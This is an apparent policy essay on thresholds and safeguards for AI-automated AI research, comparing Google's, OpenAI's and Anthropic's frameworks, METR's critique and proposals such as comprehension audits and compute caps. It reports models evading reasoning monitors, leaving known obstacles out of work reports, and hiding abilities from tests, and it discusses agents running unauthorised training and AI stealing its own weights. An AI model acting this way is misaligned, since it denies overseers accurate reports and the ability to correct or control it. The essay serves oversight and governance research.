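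The right safeguards depend on which danger the threshold is meant to address. If the danger is that nobody catches an AI system's faults, the company needs tools that detect misbehaving agents and people who understand the work, even if research is slow. If the danger is speed, everyone else needs more time. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" while the most extreme risks are emerging. A burst of progress would leave less time to deal with every AI risk, from job losses to misalignment, so the case for a threshold based on acceleration doesn't depend on any one account of how things go wrong.

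Clymer and colleagues match safeguards to dangers in much this way. They think that by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should understand how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. They also think that by the time AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic abilities, the company should warn its home government quickly about new dangers and protect its software from theft, including theft by the AI itself.

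Clymer and colleagues' threshold for rapid improvement requires both speed and autonomy. AI agents cross it only if they need very little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. A company with a thousand excellent researchers and very good AI help could improve its models just as fast without crossing it. This would be a serious gap in a binding rule, but Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and offer them as deadlines for preparing safeguards.

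### Google's two levels for AI research

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets separate levels for acceleration and automation.

| | Acceleration level 1 | Automation level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| When a model reaches it | Google has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". | It can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. |
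| The harm to prevent | Someone who stole the model could build more powerful ones sooner, and society would be less able to adapt to powerful AI and govern it. | Someone with enough computing power, or AI systems themselves, could soon reach far greater abilities, and there might be no effective defence. |
| Recommended security | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At level 3, a company might ensure that no one can access the weights alone. At level 4, it might also isolate the weights and strengthen security at its data centres.

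Google asks for less security at the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from AI systems working within a company's research process, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. A model that can replace a whole research team is more useful to a thief who has no such team. This is a good reason to treat autonomy as more serious than uplift, but it concerns theft and would hold even if autonomous systems never passed a flaw to their successors.

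A model reaches the acceleration level only after Google has used it and progress has sped up, so the harm may have begun by then. The automation level depends on what a model can do, so Google could in principle apply it before handing any research over to the model. Google also sets "alert thresholds" for both levels, which are meant to show that a model may reach a level before its next full assessment.

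The words "any team" are ambiguous. If one team is enough, a model that could replace a small group working on training data would qualify. If it has to be every team, a model wouldn't qualify until it could do the hardest research job at Google, and AI might be doing nearly all the other research before then. The cost condition could also delay the trigger. A model that did a team's work at five times the price wouldn't reach the level, although a company in a close race might gladly pay.

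Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached either level or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It can keep developing such a model without a safety case if the weights are adequately secured. Using an AI system to run Google's research would presumably count as high-risk internal use. It is less clear whether using a coding assistant that helped human researchers work twice as fast would count.

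### METR's objection to Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good test of what a company can miss by looking mainly at automation. The report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model.

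METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which would be 5% of the result in a survey of 20 people.

Another of METR's objections, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, matters more for thresholds. METR thought this acceleration could also contribute to the danger. A better survey wouldn't have solved this problem, because every researcher could correctly answer that the model couldn't replace her even if the company as a whole were doing research twice as fast.

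METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It probably would have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it also had later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic seems to have revised the report in response, since METR also reviewed planned changes and expected the public version to include them.

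In Anthropic's defence, Opus 4.6 gave only a modest speed-up and plainly couldn't do research alone, which is a long way from a catastrophe. But if full automation had been the only trigger, the rough doubling in speed that METR later estimated would not have required any new safeguards.

### How an autonomy trigger can fire late

The faster research goes, the lower a company has to set its autonomy threshold. Suppose a company needs two years to prepare its safeguards, so it sets the threshold two years of progress before the point of danger. If AI help then doubles the pace of research, the company will reach that point in one year, with its safeguards only half ready. To keep the full two years, it would have to set the threshold four years of progress before the point of danger, measured at the old pace. To allow for this problem, Google may test models more often or adjust its alert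 thresholds if progress makes its safety margin too small.

Human review may also decline well before AI becomes autonomous, and a threshold based only on what AI can do alone won't detect that.

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had crossed an autonomy threshold. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But it finds no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

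One alternative is to test a model's research ability directly, without waiting to see how much research a company hands over to it. OpenAI does this. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released publicly. High is one step below Critical, the level both models reached for cybersecurity.

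According to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*, the models had to improve the training process for a small language model in one of OpenAI's tests. Astra cut the training time by an average of 43% and Sol by 15%. Training therefore ran about 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.2 times as fast with Sol's.

A test like this can give a warning before anyone relies on the model. But it sets a clear goal and uses short experiments, so it doesn't show whether Astra could decide which research is worth doing. The skill it measures would be just as useful to a human researcher who checked every change. A High rating based on such skills means the model could contribute a lot to AI research, with or without people in charge.

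A model's research ability is also a poor guide to how well people can supervise it. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In AI research, that could mean reporting a success without mentioning that half the runs had crashed. A threshold based only on research ability would treat such a model the same as an equally skilled but more candid one.

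Google has a separate, lower level for models that can work out their situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from its own internal use. This level is more directly related to loss of control than either of the levels for AI research, because it could apply to a model that is mediocre at research but good at hiding things. However, it depends on Google's tests, and a model that is good at hiding things may also hide that ability from them.

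Tests tied to public release can also come too late, because companies use models for AI research internally. OpenAI was already using GPT-6.2 Astra internally when it published the rating. Google can test models at any stage, but it requires full assessments only before the external release of a new frontier model, or of a later version whose new abilities could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules tied to public deployment don't address the risks of automated AI research, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not released.

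### What an acceleration trigger can get wrong

Whether a company reaches an acceleration trigger depends on the period it compares itself with. Google refers to "historical rates" without giving dates. Suppose a company's pace rises by 40% every year, and its rule is to act when progress is twice as fast as in the previous year. The company will never have to act under this rule, although after five years its research will be more than five times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline avoids this, but researchers then have to compare models that are many years apart.

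Google's acceleration level also requires AI to have caused the speed-up, as does Anthropic's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is hard to judge because more computing power can also speed up progress. Suppose a rule takes effect when AI use alone has doubled the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, as METR tentatively estimates for Anthropic, total progress must be 2.25 times as fast as before to trigger the rule, or about 2.7 times as fast if AI accounts for only 60%.

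METR's interval for Anthropic's total acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the company would have crossed such a threshold. Even if the 80% were exactly right, AI use alone would have made progress between 1.4 and 2.4 times as fast. A company that wanted to avoid new safeguards could choose an analysis that kept its estimate below two.

Outsiders could not easily dispute a company's figure, because the company holds the evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may welcome signs of very fast progress, but a safety rule gives a company a reason to play them down, so its incentives don't reliably favour an accurate figure.

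Whether a capability threshold should consider the cause of faster AI progress depends on the threshold's purpose. If the worry is that governments and safety researchers can't keep up, a doubling in the pace of progress is just as bad whether it comes from AI or from a company buying more chips. A threshold for that purpose could use the total pace and skip the hardest part of the measurement, which is working out how much of the speed-up AI caused. The cause matters if the worry is a feedback loop, because a speed-up that comes from chips may stop when the spending stops.

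An acceleration trigger can also go off when nothing dangerous is happening. A company might finish its experiments twice as fast and spend the extra time testing each model more thoroughly. This may have happened to a mild degree at Anthropic in July, when the company had possibly crossed its early-warning threshold although METR judged the risk low. False alarms waste work, and people who have seen several may ignore the next one.

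The opposite error is also possible. If chips limit the pace of research, a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might not go any faster, so the acceleration trigger would never fire.

A company that acts when either trigger is met will miss fewer dangers than a company that relies on a single trigger, but it will also have more false alarms. The extra false alarms seem acceptable if the first response is modest, such as closer monitoring or an outside review. They would be much harder to defend if every alarm stopped all research.

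### Limits on the work itself

Some proposals avoid much of this measurement by regulating how companies do research. Ball's, for example, would ban AI control of AI development but not AI help. The audits, outside evaluators and incident reports he supports would apply to the largest companies at all times, so nobody would first have to establish that a model had crossed a threshold. But someone would still have to decide when human control of AI development had become a formality.

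Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people can't, they must stop developing it, and the company may not release anything that depends on it until they have fixed the failure. They can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release models, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

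The auditors would check only a sample, say ten pieces of work from a large department. If half of the department's work is understood by nobody, the auditors are almost certain to find at least one such piece. If the share is 2%, they have only an 18% chance. Such audits are therefore good for detecting that people have generally lost track of the research, but they could easily miss the one bad grader that matters. Auditors could improve their chances of catching it by choosing work that shapes the next model.

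A comprehension audit addresses the loss of human judgment whether or not AI is autonomous, so it fits the evidence better than a count of automated tasks does. It would also indirectly limit the speed of research, because a company could not build on results faster than its staff could understand them. Companies in a race would want lenient auditors to loosen that limit. An audit also can't stop people who understand a danger and go ahead anyway.

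Bodkin and colleagues also describe a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that would limit speed more directly. It would cap the computing power companies use for capabilities research and impose a delay before a new model may do AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is similar.

The delay would help with both dangers by slowing the loop in which each model helps build the next, and by giving people time to find a model's flaws before they can enter its successor's code or training data. Its weak point is the definition of a new model, since a company could keep retraining an old one in small steps and claim the delay never applied.

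The effect of a cap on computing power for research depends on whether research needs large experiments. If it does, a cap slows both people and AI systems. If AI systems can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, progress could keep speeding up under the cap. A cap that covered all research computing would at least make that speed-up easier to interpret, because extra chips could not have caused it. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can judge how autonomously an AI system does research, although they would have to decide which experiments counted as capabilities research.

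*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a milder response. They would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI progress this way would outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend starting with preparations that would be useful anyway, such as giving the government and public more insight into automated research.

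All these proposals need some way to decide which AI research is ordinary. Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards, which shifts attention from the model to how it is used. The same model might suggest code to a researcher in one team, and in another it might write the training data, build the grader and decide which version to keep, with nobody else checking the data or the grader. A test of ability would rate the model the same in both teams, but a flaw could reach the next model much more easily in the second.

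Rules based on configurations would be more precise but harder to enforce, because a company can change its permissions and review steps in an afternoon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that systems capable of improving themselves need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". The institute is working with developers and researchers on guidance for managing these risks.
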